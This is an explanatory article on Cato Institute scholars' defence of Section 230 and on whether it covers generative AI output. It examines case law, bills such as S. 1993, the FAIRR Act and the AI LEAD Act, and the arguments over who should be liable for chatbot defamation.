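# The Cato Institute on Section 230 and Liability for Generative AI

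## What Section 230 does and why Cato defends it

Section 230 is a provision of United States communications law, enacted in 1996, under which courts cannot treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a customer posts a defamatory review of a restaurant, the owner can sue the customer but generally not the website. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a user's prompt. It raises a new question under Section 230 because, when a chatbot writes something false or dangerous, it is not obvious that anyone other than the company running it provided the words.

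Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, defend Section 230 and oppose most of the new liability that legislators have proposed for AI developers. David Inserra, Cato's fellow for free expression and technology, wrote the fullest recent defence of the law, *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, which Cato published in February 2026 as Policy Analysis 1013. Jennifer Huddleston, a senior fellow in technology policy, was already working on the subject in 2019 at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Jack Solowey and Kevin Frazier have also written for Cato on AI and the law.

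Inserra's paper ends with a notice that its views should not be attributed to Cato or its directors. But Cato also takes positions in its own name. It filed a Supreme Court brief supporting NetChoice, a trade group of internet companies, against a Texas law on content moderation. The headline of the Cato Institute's March 2026 news release, *Senate Commerce Must Protect Section 230 in Order to Protect Free Speech* (2026), reads as an institutional demand, and the text repeats parts of Inserra's summary almost word for word. It is therefore fair to say that Cato supports keeping Section 230, though views on the details, including AI, belong to the individual authors.

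### The problem before 1996

Two New York cases created the problem that Congress set out to fix. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a publisher sued the online service CompuServe over statements in *Rumorville*, a newsletter that CompuServe carried but did not write. The federal court treated CompuServe as a distributor, like a newsstand, which is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel. CompuServe won because it did not know, so the safest policy for a service was not to review what it carried. But as Inserra points out, that protection lasted only until somebody complained, because the service then knew about the statement and could be liable if it did nothing.

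*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) further increased the legal risk of reviewing users' posts. A user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" board had accused a brokerage and its president of fraud. (The president pleaded guilty to financial crimes four years later.) Prodigy had content guidelines, screening software and "Board Leaders" who deleted offensive posts. It objected that it could not read every message before it appeared, but the state trial judge ruled that these practices amounted to editorial control and made Prodigy a publisher, liable for libel as a newspaper would be.

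A service therefore took on liability for everything if it moderated a little, and much less if it moderated nothing. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 in response, and the congressional conference report listed overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one of the section's specific purposes. Section 230 passed as part of the Communications Decency Act and remained in force after the Supreme Court struck down the act's indecency rules in 1997.

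### The text and the test

The core of the law is one sentence in the United States Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*: "No provider or user of an interactive computer service shall be treated as the ..." An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. Because of the words "in part", a service that helps develop a post can lose its protection for that post even if a user started it.

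"Interactive computer service" is a much broader term. It covers software tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and courts have applied it to Google, Facebook, Amazon and Craigslist, as well as to libraries and employers that provide computer access.

A second provision protects services that remove, in good faith, material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Inserra presents the first provision as the answer to *Cubby* and the second as the answer to *Stratton Oakmont*. This slightly oversimplifies, because Prodigy lost when the judge classed it as a publisher, which the first provision rules out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), an overview by Congress's research staff, courts also apply the first provision to decisions to take content down, so in practice services rely mostly on the first provision.

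Judges turn that sentence into three conditions, which Inserra takes from *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009):

- the defendant is an interactive computer service;
- the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker;
- the claim derives from content that the defendant did not create.

If all three conditions hold, the court dismisses the case. (Inserra credits *Barnes* with the first version of the test, though the Congressional Research Service also traces the three questions to a 2007 decision.) *Barnes* also shows how the second condition can fail. Yahoo promised the plaintiff to remove harmful content, she relied on the promise, and Yahoo broke it. The court let that claim proceed because the alleged liability came from the promise, not from publishing.

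How much the sentence protects depends heavily on an early interpretation of it, so courts could narrow the protection considerably without Congress amending the law. *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) arose after a hoaxer posted advertisements for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran notified AOL and argued that it was then liable as a distributor, as *Cubby* implied. The federal appeals court held that a distributor is a kind of publisher, so AOL was protected even after being notified. Other appeals courts largely followed. Inserra calls this a faithful interpretation, but Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in 2020 that Section 230 may leave distributor liability intact, and in 2022 the court that decided *Zeran* adopted a narrower definition of publishing.

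Congress excluded federal criminal prosecutions, copyright and trademark suits, and claims under certain communications privacy laws from Section 230's protection. In 2018 it also excluded certain sex-trafficking claims. Otherwise, Section 230 preempts, or overrides, state law that conflicts with it.

### When a service answers for content itself

The leading case on the third condition is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site made users answer questions by choosing from menus, and those questions and answers enabled illegal housing discrimination. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 did not cover this part of the site because the questions and menus were the company's own speech. The court held that Section 230 did cover the "additional comments" box, where users typed whatever they liked.

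*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) concerned a Snapchat "speed filter" that recorded how fast a user was moving and seemed to reward fast driving. A fatal high-speed crash followed. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the Ninth Circuit found that the claim treated Snap as the manufacturer of a badly designed product, not as a publisher. Snap could have met its alleged duty without altering anything its users made. Inserra reads the case as a second *Roommates.com*, in which Snap helped to create the content because its filter changed the user's picture, but that was not the court's reasoning.

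If *Lemmon* is about creating content, a feature that merely ranks or recommends posts stays protected, since it adds nothing to them. If it is about design, plaintiffs can sue over any flaw a company could fix without changing or removing users' posts. Courts have not settled how far the design theory goes. In 2008 the Fifth Circuit rejected a claim that MySpace lacked basic safety measures for minors, calling it another way of suing over users' communications. In 2019 the Second Circuit rejected a similar claim against the dating app Grindr from a man whose former boyfriend had used fake profiles to send more than 1,400 strangers to his home and workplace. The Third Circuit went the other way in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), holding that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression. Inserra thinks that decision was wrong, because a user made the dangerous video.

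A company that can't use Section 230 as a defense can still win the lawsuit. The plaintiff in a case like *Lemmon* must prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm.

### Why Inserra would keep the law

Inserra answers critics who call Section 230 a special gift to large technology companies by drawing on Skorup and Huddleston (2019). They traced how American courts had been loosening liability for those who pass on other people's speech since the 1930s, first for telegraph and radio and later for broadcasters. On this account, Congress quickly and clearly wrote down a rule that judges might have reached on their own. That is plausible but hard to test, and the only two early internet cases pointed to a less protective rule.

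The more practical argument is about the cost of being right. A company that would win at trial may not survive long enough to get there. Inserra's figures come from Engine's *Primer*, a 2019 survey by an advocacy group for start-ups, which interviewed in-house and outside lawyers about what such suits cost to defend:

| Stage of the lawsuit | Cost to the defendant |
|---|---|
| Before a complaint | up to about $3,000 |
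| Motion to dismiss | $15,000 to $80,000, typically no more than $40,000 |
| Early motion for summary judgment | $15,000 to $150,000 or more |
| Through discovery | $100,000 to $500,000 or more |

Engine's later report, *Startups, Content Moderation, & Section 230*, confirmed the figures as of 2021 and put $80,000 at nearly a month of operating resources for an average start-up with seed funding. Large companies can absorb sums that small ones often cannot, so Inserra expects a weaker Section 230 to entrench the companies its critics most dislike. Daphne Keller, a Stanford scholar and former Google lawyer, made the same point to a Senate committee in March 2026, citing Veoh, a YouTube rival that won its lawsuit but went bankrupt in the process.

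These numbers are rough because few cases reach discovery, so most of the lawyers could only guess at its cost. A motion to dismiss also doesn't always end the case. Engine notes that plaintiffs can almost always amend the complaint and allege that the company wrote the content itself. The gap between the second row and the last also overstates what Section 230 saves, since some suits would fail early without it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled for the platform without reaching Section 230. The saving per case is probably large where Section 230 is the only way to end a suit early, but neither Engine nor Inserra estimates how many such cases there are.

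Inserra's evidence on start-ups is weaker. He reports that 28 percent of social media start-ups succeeded, against just under 8 percent of digital music start-ups, which face stricter rules under copyright law. His figures come from Masnick (2019), *Don't Shoot the Message Board*, a study that NetChoice co-published. Masnick found 5,554 venture-funded social media companies in the business database Crunchbase, just under 28 percent of which had a successful exit, meaning a sale or stock market listing that paid off for investors. For music, he counted 12 successes among 158 funded companies.

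The two groups differ in far more than their liability rules. A streaming service such as Spotify or Pandora must pay for the music it plays, however lenient the law is about users' uploads. Masnick concedes that "many other factors" are at work. The counting is also a problem. The music data held 43 companies that had gone public or been bought, and Masnick reviewed them by hand and kept 12. Some of the removals were clearly right, since the database had counted Apple as a music company and some of the sales were at a loss. But he doesn't describe a similar review of the roughly 1,500 social media successes. If all 43 music companies had venture funding, the music success rate without the removals would be 27 percent, about the same as for social media. Social media companies also had a higher shut-down rate, 10 percent against 8.2 percent for music, although Masnick suspects that more of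 the music companies had quietly closed.

The comparison shows that investors in digital music did badly, which fits the view that heavier liability deters new companies. It cannot show how much of the difference liability caused, so it does not show that Section 230 more than triples a start-up's chances. Masnick's before-and-after comparisons are a better design in principle, but their results are mixed. Investment deals for start-ups of every kind in India rose 139 percent in the three years after a 2015 ruling that protected platforms, while a similar ruling in Argentina produced no clear boost.

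The 2018 sex-trafficking exception to Section 230, known as FOSTA, is the closest thing to an experiment in removing the law's protection. Congress passed it largely in response to Backpage, a classified advertising site that edited advertisements to hide signs of trafficking. Inserra argues that platforms reacted by deleting lawful material, including sex education and sex workers' warnings about dangerous clients, and that some sites shut down. Prosecutors rarely used FOSTA, and existing criminal law was enough to convict Backpage's owners of money laundering in 2023.

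This is better evidence than the start-up figures because it concerns a change to Section 230 itself. The mechanism is also easy to believe, because a platform gains little from hosting any one risky post and could lose a lot. But Inserra gives no count of what disappeared, and FOSTA not only removed a legal protection but also created a new federal offence of running a site with intent to promote prostitution. Some of the retreat was surely a response to that offence. His claim that nobody has successfully used FOSTA to hold a platform liable in a civil suit also needs qualifying, because one of the authorities he cites for it, *G.G. v. Salesforce* (2023), is an appeals court decision that let a trafficking victim's suit against a software supplier go ahead.

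Repeal looks unlikely for now. Lima-Strong reported in *Transcript* (2026) that senators of both parties largely rejected it at the March 2026 hearing, with no sign of agreement on anything smaller. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, complained that defenders treat the law as though any reform would be catastrophic. Inserra worries that small changes to the law invite large ones, but he would still consider a clearer definition of when a platform "develops" content. Sepia filters and algorithms that rank posts would stay protected, but tools that add the platform's own words, images or substantial graphics would not. Inserra expects many judges to find that generative AI is one of these unprotected tools.

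## Whether Section 230 covers AI output, and the bills to exclude it

In his February 2026 paper for the Cato Institute, Inserra sets out two readings of how Section 230 applies to generative AI. One treats a chatbot as a more elaborate search engine. On this reading, a chatbot works only because its developer trained it on material that other people wrote, and its answer is a complex summary of that material, prompted by a user. Supporters cite *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 protected Google from liability for the text snippets under its search results. Someone else had written all the text in the snippet at issue, but it gave a false impression because it ran together two neighbouring entries in a list of Texas cases, putting Colin O'Kroley's name next to the words "indecency with a child".

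On the authorship reading, the chatbot creates new content, so the company behind it is an information content provider and gets no protection. Cox and Wyden, who wrote the law, both take this view. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* quotes Cox's 2023 statement that when ChatGPT creates unlawful content, "Section 230 will not be a defense." Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same that year during the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*. He said AI now writes poetry and polemics, which "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content." Those verbs come from the statute's description of an interactive computer service. A chatbot company that fits the description could still be denied protection, because a company can be both a service and a content provider, as Roommates.com was.

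Inserra calls the search-engine reading "logically consistent" but thinks it "highly likely" that a significant portion of judges will prefer the authorship reading. He expects the litigation to be long and costly even if the industry eventually wins. He concludes that generative AI may need additional legal protection, and that policymakers should consider how Section 230 "or a similar framework" could provide it. He does not say what that framework would contain, which companies it would protect, or whether they would have to do anything in return.

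Inserra expects the authorship reading to win partly because the word "generative" implies creation. That reason is weak, since the industry's name for a product doesn't determine what a 1996 statute means. His proposed amendment is a better reason, because it would leave tools that add the platform's own words unprotected, and adding words is most of what a chatbot does. He never formally chooses between the readings, but his amendment seems to favour the authorship reading.

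### A dentist sues a chatbot company

An invented example shows where the readings part. Suppose a patient posts a review saying that a dentist, Dr. Rowe, reused a dirty needle. The review is false. Somebody else later asks a chatbot whether Rowe is any good, and gets this reply:

- One reviewer wrote, "Dr. Rowe reused a dirty needle on me."
- Patients have complained about unsterile needles at the practice.
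- Rowe has a conviction for insurance fraud.

There is no conviction, and no source mentions one. Rowe sues the company that runs the chatbot for defamation over all three sentences.

The company easily meets the first two conditions of the *Barnes* test, because the definition of an interactive computer service is broad enough to cover a chatbot and a defamation claim treats the defendant as a publisher. The case therefore depends on whether the company created the content. The answer can differ from sentence to sentence, just as Roommates.com lost protection for its menus but kept it for its comments box.

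The company should win on the quotation because the patient wrote those words and the chatbot repeated them, much as Google did in *O'Kroley*. Rowe can still sue the patient.

The summary is a harder case. Courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to whatever makes the content unlawful. If the chatbot had written that one reviewer alleged a dirty needle, the company could say the falsehood was entirely the patient's. But the chatbot attributed the allegation to several patients, and Rowe would argue that this made the accusation worse. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an August client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives summaries of user reviews as an example of a question courts have yet to answer.

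The company should lose its protection for the invented conviction, because nobody else provided the information. To keep that protection, a defender of the search-engine reading would have to argue that the training data provided a statement it does not contain. Real plaintiffs have made allegations like Rowe's. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* describes *Wolf River v. Google*, a suit over the AI Overview that Google places above its search results. The overview allegedly made claims about the plaintiff company that existed nowhere on the internet, and cited sources that did not contain them.

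Inserra's proposed line would probably remove Section 230 protection from both the summary and the invented claim, since the chatbot supplied the words of both. The lawsuit would continue, but Rowe would still have to prove the other elements of defamation, including fault.

### What courts have decided

The clearest rulings so far concern advertising tools, and they fit Inserra's prediction. In March 2026 a federal court in California ruled in two lawsuits over Facebook advertisements that scammers had used in a scheme to inflate the price of Chinese penny stocks. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had used AI to write some of the false text. The court refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, reasoning that although the scammers had inspired the language, it "is still the creation of Meta." Tushnet's *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers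 defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) explains that the judge distinguished between structuring information that users provide, which Section 230 allows, and creating information.

In the other lawsuit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs focused on the algorithms that spread the advertisements, and the court accepted Meta's Section 230 defence. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* that the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped to create the ads. Both cases involved the same defendant and the same kind of fraud, which makes them unusually easy to compare. The law professor Eric Goldman says in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) that one could read *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 has little application to new AI output, as opposed to material that a model repeats verbatim. The same distinction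 separates Rowe's invented conviction from the quoted review.

*Bouck* is still weak authority. A trial court decided it on the plaintiffs' allegations, before anyone had proved what the tool wrote. Meta eventually won without Section 230 because, according to Goldman, the court later held that federal securities law preempted the claims. *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), from the same district, limits how far the reasoning goes. According to Crowell & Moring, the court found that a platform does not lose its protection by using AI to moderate posts.

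Some defendants have not relied on Section 230 at all. The activist Robert Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools produced between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. According to Judge Adams's opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Google's motion to dismiss argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged damages, publication to others, or actual malice (knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is), but did not raise Section 230. The Delaware court rejected all three arguments in July 2026 and let the suit proceed. Fortune (2025) quotes an observer who noted that Character.AI, the chatbot company in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, had not claimed Section 230 either. Companies choose their defences for many reasons, but one that expected to win on Section 230 would have a strong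 incentive to raise it early, when a win saves the most money.

A regional court in Munich faced the same factual question under different law when it temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews. Techdirt, a technology policy site, reported in July 2026 that the court treated the overviews as Google's own content, partly because they drew connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The ruling does not bind U.S. courts, but it shows how an AI summary can differ from the snippet in *O'Kroley*.

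A ruling issued since Inserra wrote supports his worry about cost. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal a trial judge's denial of Section 230 protection. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope (2026) warns that services large and small will find it harder to end lawsuits early. If an AI developer relied on the search-engine reading in the western states and the trial judge rejected it, the developer might now have to fight the whole case before an appeals court considered the question.

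### Huddleston on *Anderson v. TikTok*

*Anderson* provides another basis for concluding that Section 230 does not cover AI, one that Cato's Jennifer Huddleston considers dangerous. The case concerned a young girl who died after attempting a "blackout challenge" that her family said TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The Third Circuit drew on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which a Supreme Court majority described compiling a feed as expressive activity that the First Amendment protects. The Third Circuit reasoned that if the feed is TikTok's own expression, it is not information provided by another, so Section 230 does not cover it.

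In the law review article *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice*, Huddleston objects that this sets the two protections against each other, because a platform that gains First Amendment protection for its choices loses Section 230 protection for them. Like Inserra, she worries that the cost of winning a lawsuit could ruin a small company. She then extends the argument to AI. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, gathers a great deal of information and responds to a request with "a form of recommendation." If Section 230 doesn't protect recommendations, she concludes, it is unlikely to protect AI products. She also expects platforms to become more reluctant to use AI for moderation or to build it into their services.

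Her inference holds in one direction, because a court that denies TikTok protection for selecting a video it did not alter is very unlikely to protect a company whose software wrote the words. But overturning *Anderson* would not bring chatbots under Section 230. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit protected recommendation algorithms as a way of distributing users' content, and no user invented Rowe's conviction. *Anderson* therefore matters more for AI that sorts or removes other people's posts than for AI that writes.

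Huddleston and Inserra agree that *Anderson* is wrong, but their reasoning has different implications for AI. She describes a language model as a large collection of algorithms, which makes it similar to a recommendation system. He distinguishes curating content from creating it, which leaves a language model unprotected. Huddleston also writes that the law's authors have not clearly said whether Section 230 fully covers output from services like ChatGPT. Inserra says they have both rejected the idea, and Cox's words support him. The headline of the news report that Huddleston cites also supports him. It reads, "Section 230 Co-Author Says the Law Doesn't Protect AI Chatbots." Huddleston leaves the wider question of generative AI for another article, and would rather have the Supreme Court clarify the treatment of algorithms than invite Congress to reopen the law.

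### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to settle the question by statute, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993). Under its text, the U.S. Senate's *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023), Section 230 would no longer limit any civil claim or criminal charge against a service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. The definition covers any AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. The bill would keep only the protection for removing objectionable material in good faith.

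The sponsors presented their bill as a clarification. In his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), Senator Josh Hawley argued that lawmakers had made a mistake with Section 230 and the large technology companies, and should not repeat it with AI. Masnick replied in Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* that nobody would need a bill to exclude AI companies from Section 230 if the law did not already cover them. He also thought the bill would strip Section 230 protection from search summaries that courts had previously found it covered.

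The most detailed criticism came in a December 2023 coalition letter published by the R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank. The signatories objected mainly to the word "involves", because it does not require the AI to have contributed anything unlawful. They imagined a musician who writes libellous lyrics and uses a platform's AI tool to sing them. The platform would lose its protection because it provided the tool, even though the musician supplied every false word. The signatories also feared that the definition would cover autocomplete and perhaps spellcheckers, and that a platform could not tell which posts its users had written with its own tools.

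They also argued that because platforms increasingly use generative AI to flag posts, a lawsuit over a deleted post would "involve" generative AI too. The company would then have to rely on the good-faith provision. Good faith depends on facts, so a judge could seldom resolve it on an early motion to dismiss, and the company would face the discovery costs that Engine's lawyers described.

The letter is persuasive about the musician but overstates its case elsewhere. It warns that a social media company could become liable for all its users' posts merely because it offered grammar suggestions. But the bill's exclusion depends on the conduct underlying the claim, and a court could easily find that a post written without the grammar tool has nothing to do with it. Plaintiffs would test the point in court, and the expense is a real objection, but a smaller one than the near-total repeal of Section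 230 that the signatories predicted. Narrower wording that withdrew protection only for content created by a service's own AI would answer most of that objection.

The signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Cato did not sign, and it is not on the longer list later published by TechFreedom, which helped to organise the letter. Inserra does not discuss the bill in the body of his paper. Huddleston comes closest, complaining in passing that the most relevant proposal of that Congress sought to remove Section 230 protection from AI products, and citing an article against the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in a footnote. Cato's opposition to S. 1993 is therefore largely inferred from its general case. Inserra's proposals suggest that he would object more to the bill's breadth and the risk of reopening Section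 230 than to the idea that a company should answer for words its software adds.

On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. According to the transcript in Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, Cruz complained that the Commerce Committee had held no debate or testimony on the bill. He also raised competition with China, saying that investors had put over $38 billion into American AI start-ups that year, more than 14 times the Chinese figure. Hawley reminded Cruz of his earlier view that the best remedy for large technology companies might be to let people sue them. Cruz said he was still open to that, but wanted liability to be "focused and targeted" and did not want to unleash trial lawyers on every AI company. He called Section 230 too broad and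 did not argue that it covers AI output.

S. 1993 never left committee, and *Bill Texts* (2023), from the legislative tracker LegiScan, lists it as dead. By March 2026 Hawley had joined Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, on legislation to exclude generative AI from Section 230, and Senator Marsha Blackburn has proposed repealing the section. None of these proposals had become law by late 2026, so it is still up to the courts to decide whether Section 230 covers AI output.

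### Who would be left to sue

Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, urged the Senate Commerce Committee to pass the Hawley–Durbin legislation. Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, bases his argument on the word "another" in the statute. He argues that because a company chooses the training data, fine-tunes the model and sets the terms on which it runs, the model's output is the company's own information, whatever the user typed. He accepts that Section 230 may still protect a platform that merely hosts posts its users made with AI. This exclusion is narrower than the one in S. 1993, which could have reached such posts whenever the platform also supplied the AI tool.

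Carson thinks the text already excludes AI output. When Masnick asks why anyone then needs a bill, Carson replies that "textually plain answers do not always survive contact with courts", and he offers *Zeran* as the example. An early ruling for an AI company might stand for decades. The rulings since 2024 make that less likely than it may have seemed in 2023, although no higher court has to follow them.

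The law professor Eugene Volokh has made probably the strongest objection to covering AI output. In a 2023 paper that Reason quotes, he wrote that immunity for libellous output would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone." When Section 230 protects a review site, a restaurant owner can still sue the reviewer. Rowe could not reasonably sue the person who asked whether she was a good dentist, and a chatbot is not a legal person, so if the company were also immune, she would have no one to sue over the invented conviction.

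This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to extend Inserra's defence of Section 230 to AI, because that defence assumes there is another speaker. Inserra says the law is meant to hold people liable for their own unlawful speech while protecting the intermediaries that carry it. He proposes a national standard for unmasking anonymous posters so that victims can reach them, but unmasking cannot help when no human made the statement. His other arguments for protecting AI, about the technology's importance and competition with Chinese firms, do not address the victim's position.

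The objection is weaker when a user deliberately extracts the falsehood, because the victim can then pursue that user. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, has based a proposal on that difference. In 2023 she was a leading advocate of the search-engine reading, and the coalition letter cites her for it. She has since told Reason that chatbots express their developers' editorial framing, which puts the companies at least partly outside Section 230. She now expects that generative AI will eventually need its own form of immunity, and finds it hard to justify liability where a company has taken reasonable precautions and a user deliberately gets around them. Her proposal is more specific than Inserra's "similar framework". An immunity limited to deliberate circumvention would not block Rowe's claim over the conviction, because the person who asked about her did not get around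 any precautions.

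## New liability for AI developers

Excluding AI from Section 230 would only remove a defence. Several bills in Congress would go further by giving injured people new claims against AI companies or making existing claims easier to prove. Cato's scholars object that such bills often hold the wrong party liable.

### The FAIRR Act

Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) Act in December 2023. One of their concerns was that criminals could use deepfakes to disrupt financial markets, according to Barnabi in *Sen. Warner leads introduction of legislation*.

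The U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023) deals mostly with coordination among regulators, but one section would change who is liable. Anyone who "directly or indirectly, deploys or causes to be deployed" an AI model would be liable for what the model does, and for any outcome of its use, as if that person had done it. Courts would treat the person as having whatever intent or negligence the securities laws require. The only defense would be having taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation, such as enforcing written compliance policies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors who can already sue under the securities laws would have less to prove, but the bill would not give anyone else the right to sue.

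Jack Solowey, writing as a Cato policy analyst on financial technology, criticizes the bill in The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*. He reads it as a rule against AI providers, the companies behind the models, but the text is less clear. A brokerage that uses a model plainly deploys it, and a company that offers a chatbot to the public probably does too. It is debatable whether a developer that only licenses a model to a brokerage "causes" its deployment. The bill names developers in another sentence, which bars them from contracting out of liability for design defects, so its drafters could have named them here too. On a narrow reading, the clause would apply mainly to the financial firms that Solowey thinks should be responsible.

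Solowey's main argument concerns the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Economists want that party to be liable because it then has a reason to take the cheapest effective precaution. A brokerage has a compliance team and knows what it is using the model for. He thinks even an amateur investor can probably prevent violations more cheaply than the developer, because legal advice about one known activity usually costs less than a programme to guard against every possible violation.

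Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 200 brokerages use the same model to draft emails to clients, and some drafts make promises that break the rules. Unless someone catches them, these drafts cause $50,000 of harm a year at each brokerage, or $10 million in total. A compliance officer at each brokerage could catch them for $5,000 a year. The developer could also catch them for $8 million a year, but it would have to learn about every customer's business and check each draft against all the relevant rules.

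In a version of this example with one fact changed, the drafts are misleading because a flaw in the model makes it invent past returns for real funds, and the developer can correct the flaw for $200,000 a year.

| Cause of the violation (invented figures) | Cost to the 200 brokerages | Cost to the developer | Least-cost avoider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises that break rules specific to each firm's business | $1 million | $8 million | The brokerages |
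| Invented past returns | $1 million | $200,000 | The developer |

Solowey's principle puts liability on a different party in each row. The result also depends on the number of users. He compares one user's legal bill with the cost of the developer's whole compliance programme, but a single programme could serve every user. If the programme in the first row still cost $8 million as users were added, the developer would become the cheaper avoider once more than 1,600 brokerages used the model. Solowey could fairly respond that most users never do anything that requires securities advice, so their combined bill may stay small. His argument is strong where a regulated firm stands between the model and the investor, but much weaker where the model itself is faulty.

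Solowey concedes that always holding the provider liable would save courts time in working out who was responsible. Following the legal scholar Richard Epstein, he argues that this saving has to be weighed against any damage to incentives. He also cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks that full liability for every kind of output would probably bankrupt AI companies. Cowen's warning is about a much larger liability than the one in the FAIRR Act, which covers only securities violations and excuses anyone who took reasonable steps.

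If a small-time fraudster uses a chatbot to deceive investors, regulators and plaintiffs will also be tempted to pursue the chatbot's famous provider, which can pay a large judgment. Solowey expects AI companies to regularly pay for other people's wrongdoing. The reasonable-steps defence would protect a careful company from the judgment, but the company would often still have to pay legal bills, as happens under Section 230's good-faith provision.

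Solowey argues that the bill clashes with product liability and agency law. In most states, product liability covers injuries to people and property but not purely economic losses, which are the usual result of a securities violation. A developer can sometimes escape liability if the user modified the product or used it abnormally, and prompting a model to break the law is arguably one or the other. Under agency law, a principal such as an employer is liable for what an agent does within the scope of the job. Even if the developer were the principal and the model its agent, a court would have to decide whether the model had acted within that scope.

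These comparisons do little to settle who should be liable. The securities laws exist largely to deal with economic losses, so the limits of product liability are little help in deciding who should pay under those laws. A model that drafts emails for a brokerage is more naturally the brokerage's agent than the developer's. This supports Solowey's conclusion about brokerages but leaves open who should be liable for a flaw in the model.

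Solowey's objection about intent is stronger. Private plaintiffs who sue for securities fraud under the main federal statute must allege that the defendant meant to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Under the FAIRR Act, a company with poor compliance policies could be liable for fraud without meaning to deceive anyone. Solowey points out that Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, interpreted the bill as proposing strict liability. But the bill is closer to negligence, because it would excuse a company that took reasonable steps, which strict liability would not. The company would probably have to prove that it took them. This would still be a large change to the law of fraud, and Congress could avoid it by making careless deployment a separate, lesser violation.

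The 2023 bill expired, but Warner and Kennedy introduced a new one, the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), in the U.S. Senate in August. According to PRIA's *FAIRR Act*, a summary from a legislation tracker, the bill would have the SEC write rules on testing, monitoring and human oversight of AI for brokers, dealers, companies that issue securities and some others. The rules would apply to the kind of firm that Solowey considers best placed to prevent violations.

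### The AI LEAD Act

Solowey's point about economic loss would not help a developer under the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue for financial or reputational injury, emotional distress, physical injury, and property damage.

In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley notes that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and asks why AI should be different. The sponsors' summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (Senate Judiciary Committee), argues that companies have put speed ahead of safety and blames chatbots for contributing to the deaths of several teenagers. The sponsors expect the prospect of paying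 damages to make companies choose sensible precautions, which the bill does not specify.

Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), individuals, groups of individuals in a class action, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General could sue in federal court. They would have to show that it is more likely than not that one of these caused the harm:

- a defective design, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk;
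- inadequate instructions or warnings about a risk that the developer knew of or should have foreseen;
- a broken express warranty, such as a specific promise about what the product does;
- a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer "exercised all possible care."

Some exceptions help plaintiffs. Plaintiffs would not need to show an alternative design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable". The law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not define this term. A court could also infer a defect from the kind of accident, without proof of a specific flaw. Developers would not have to warn about obvious risks, but the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18.

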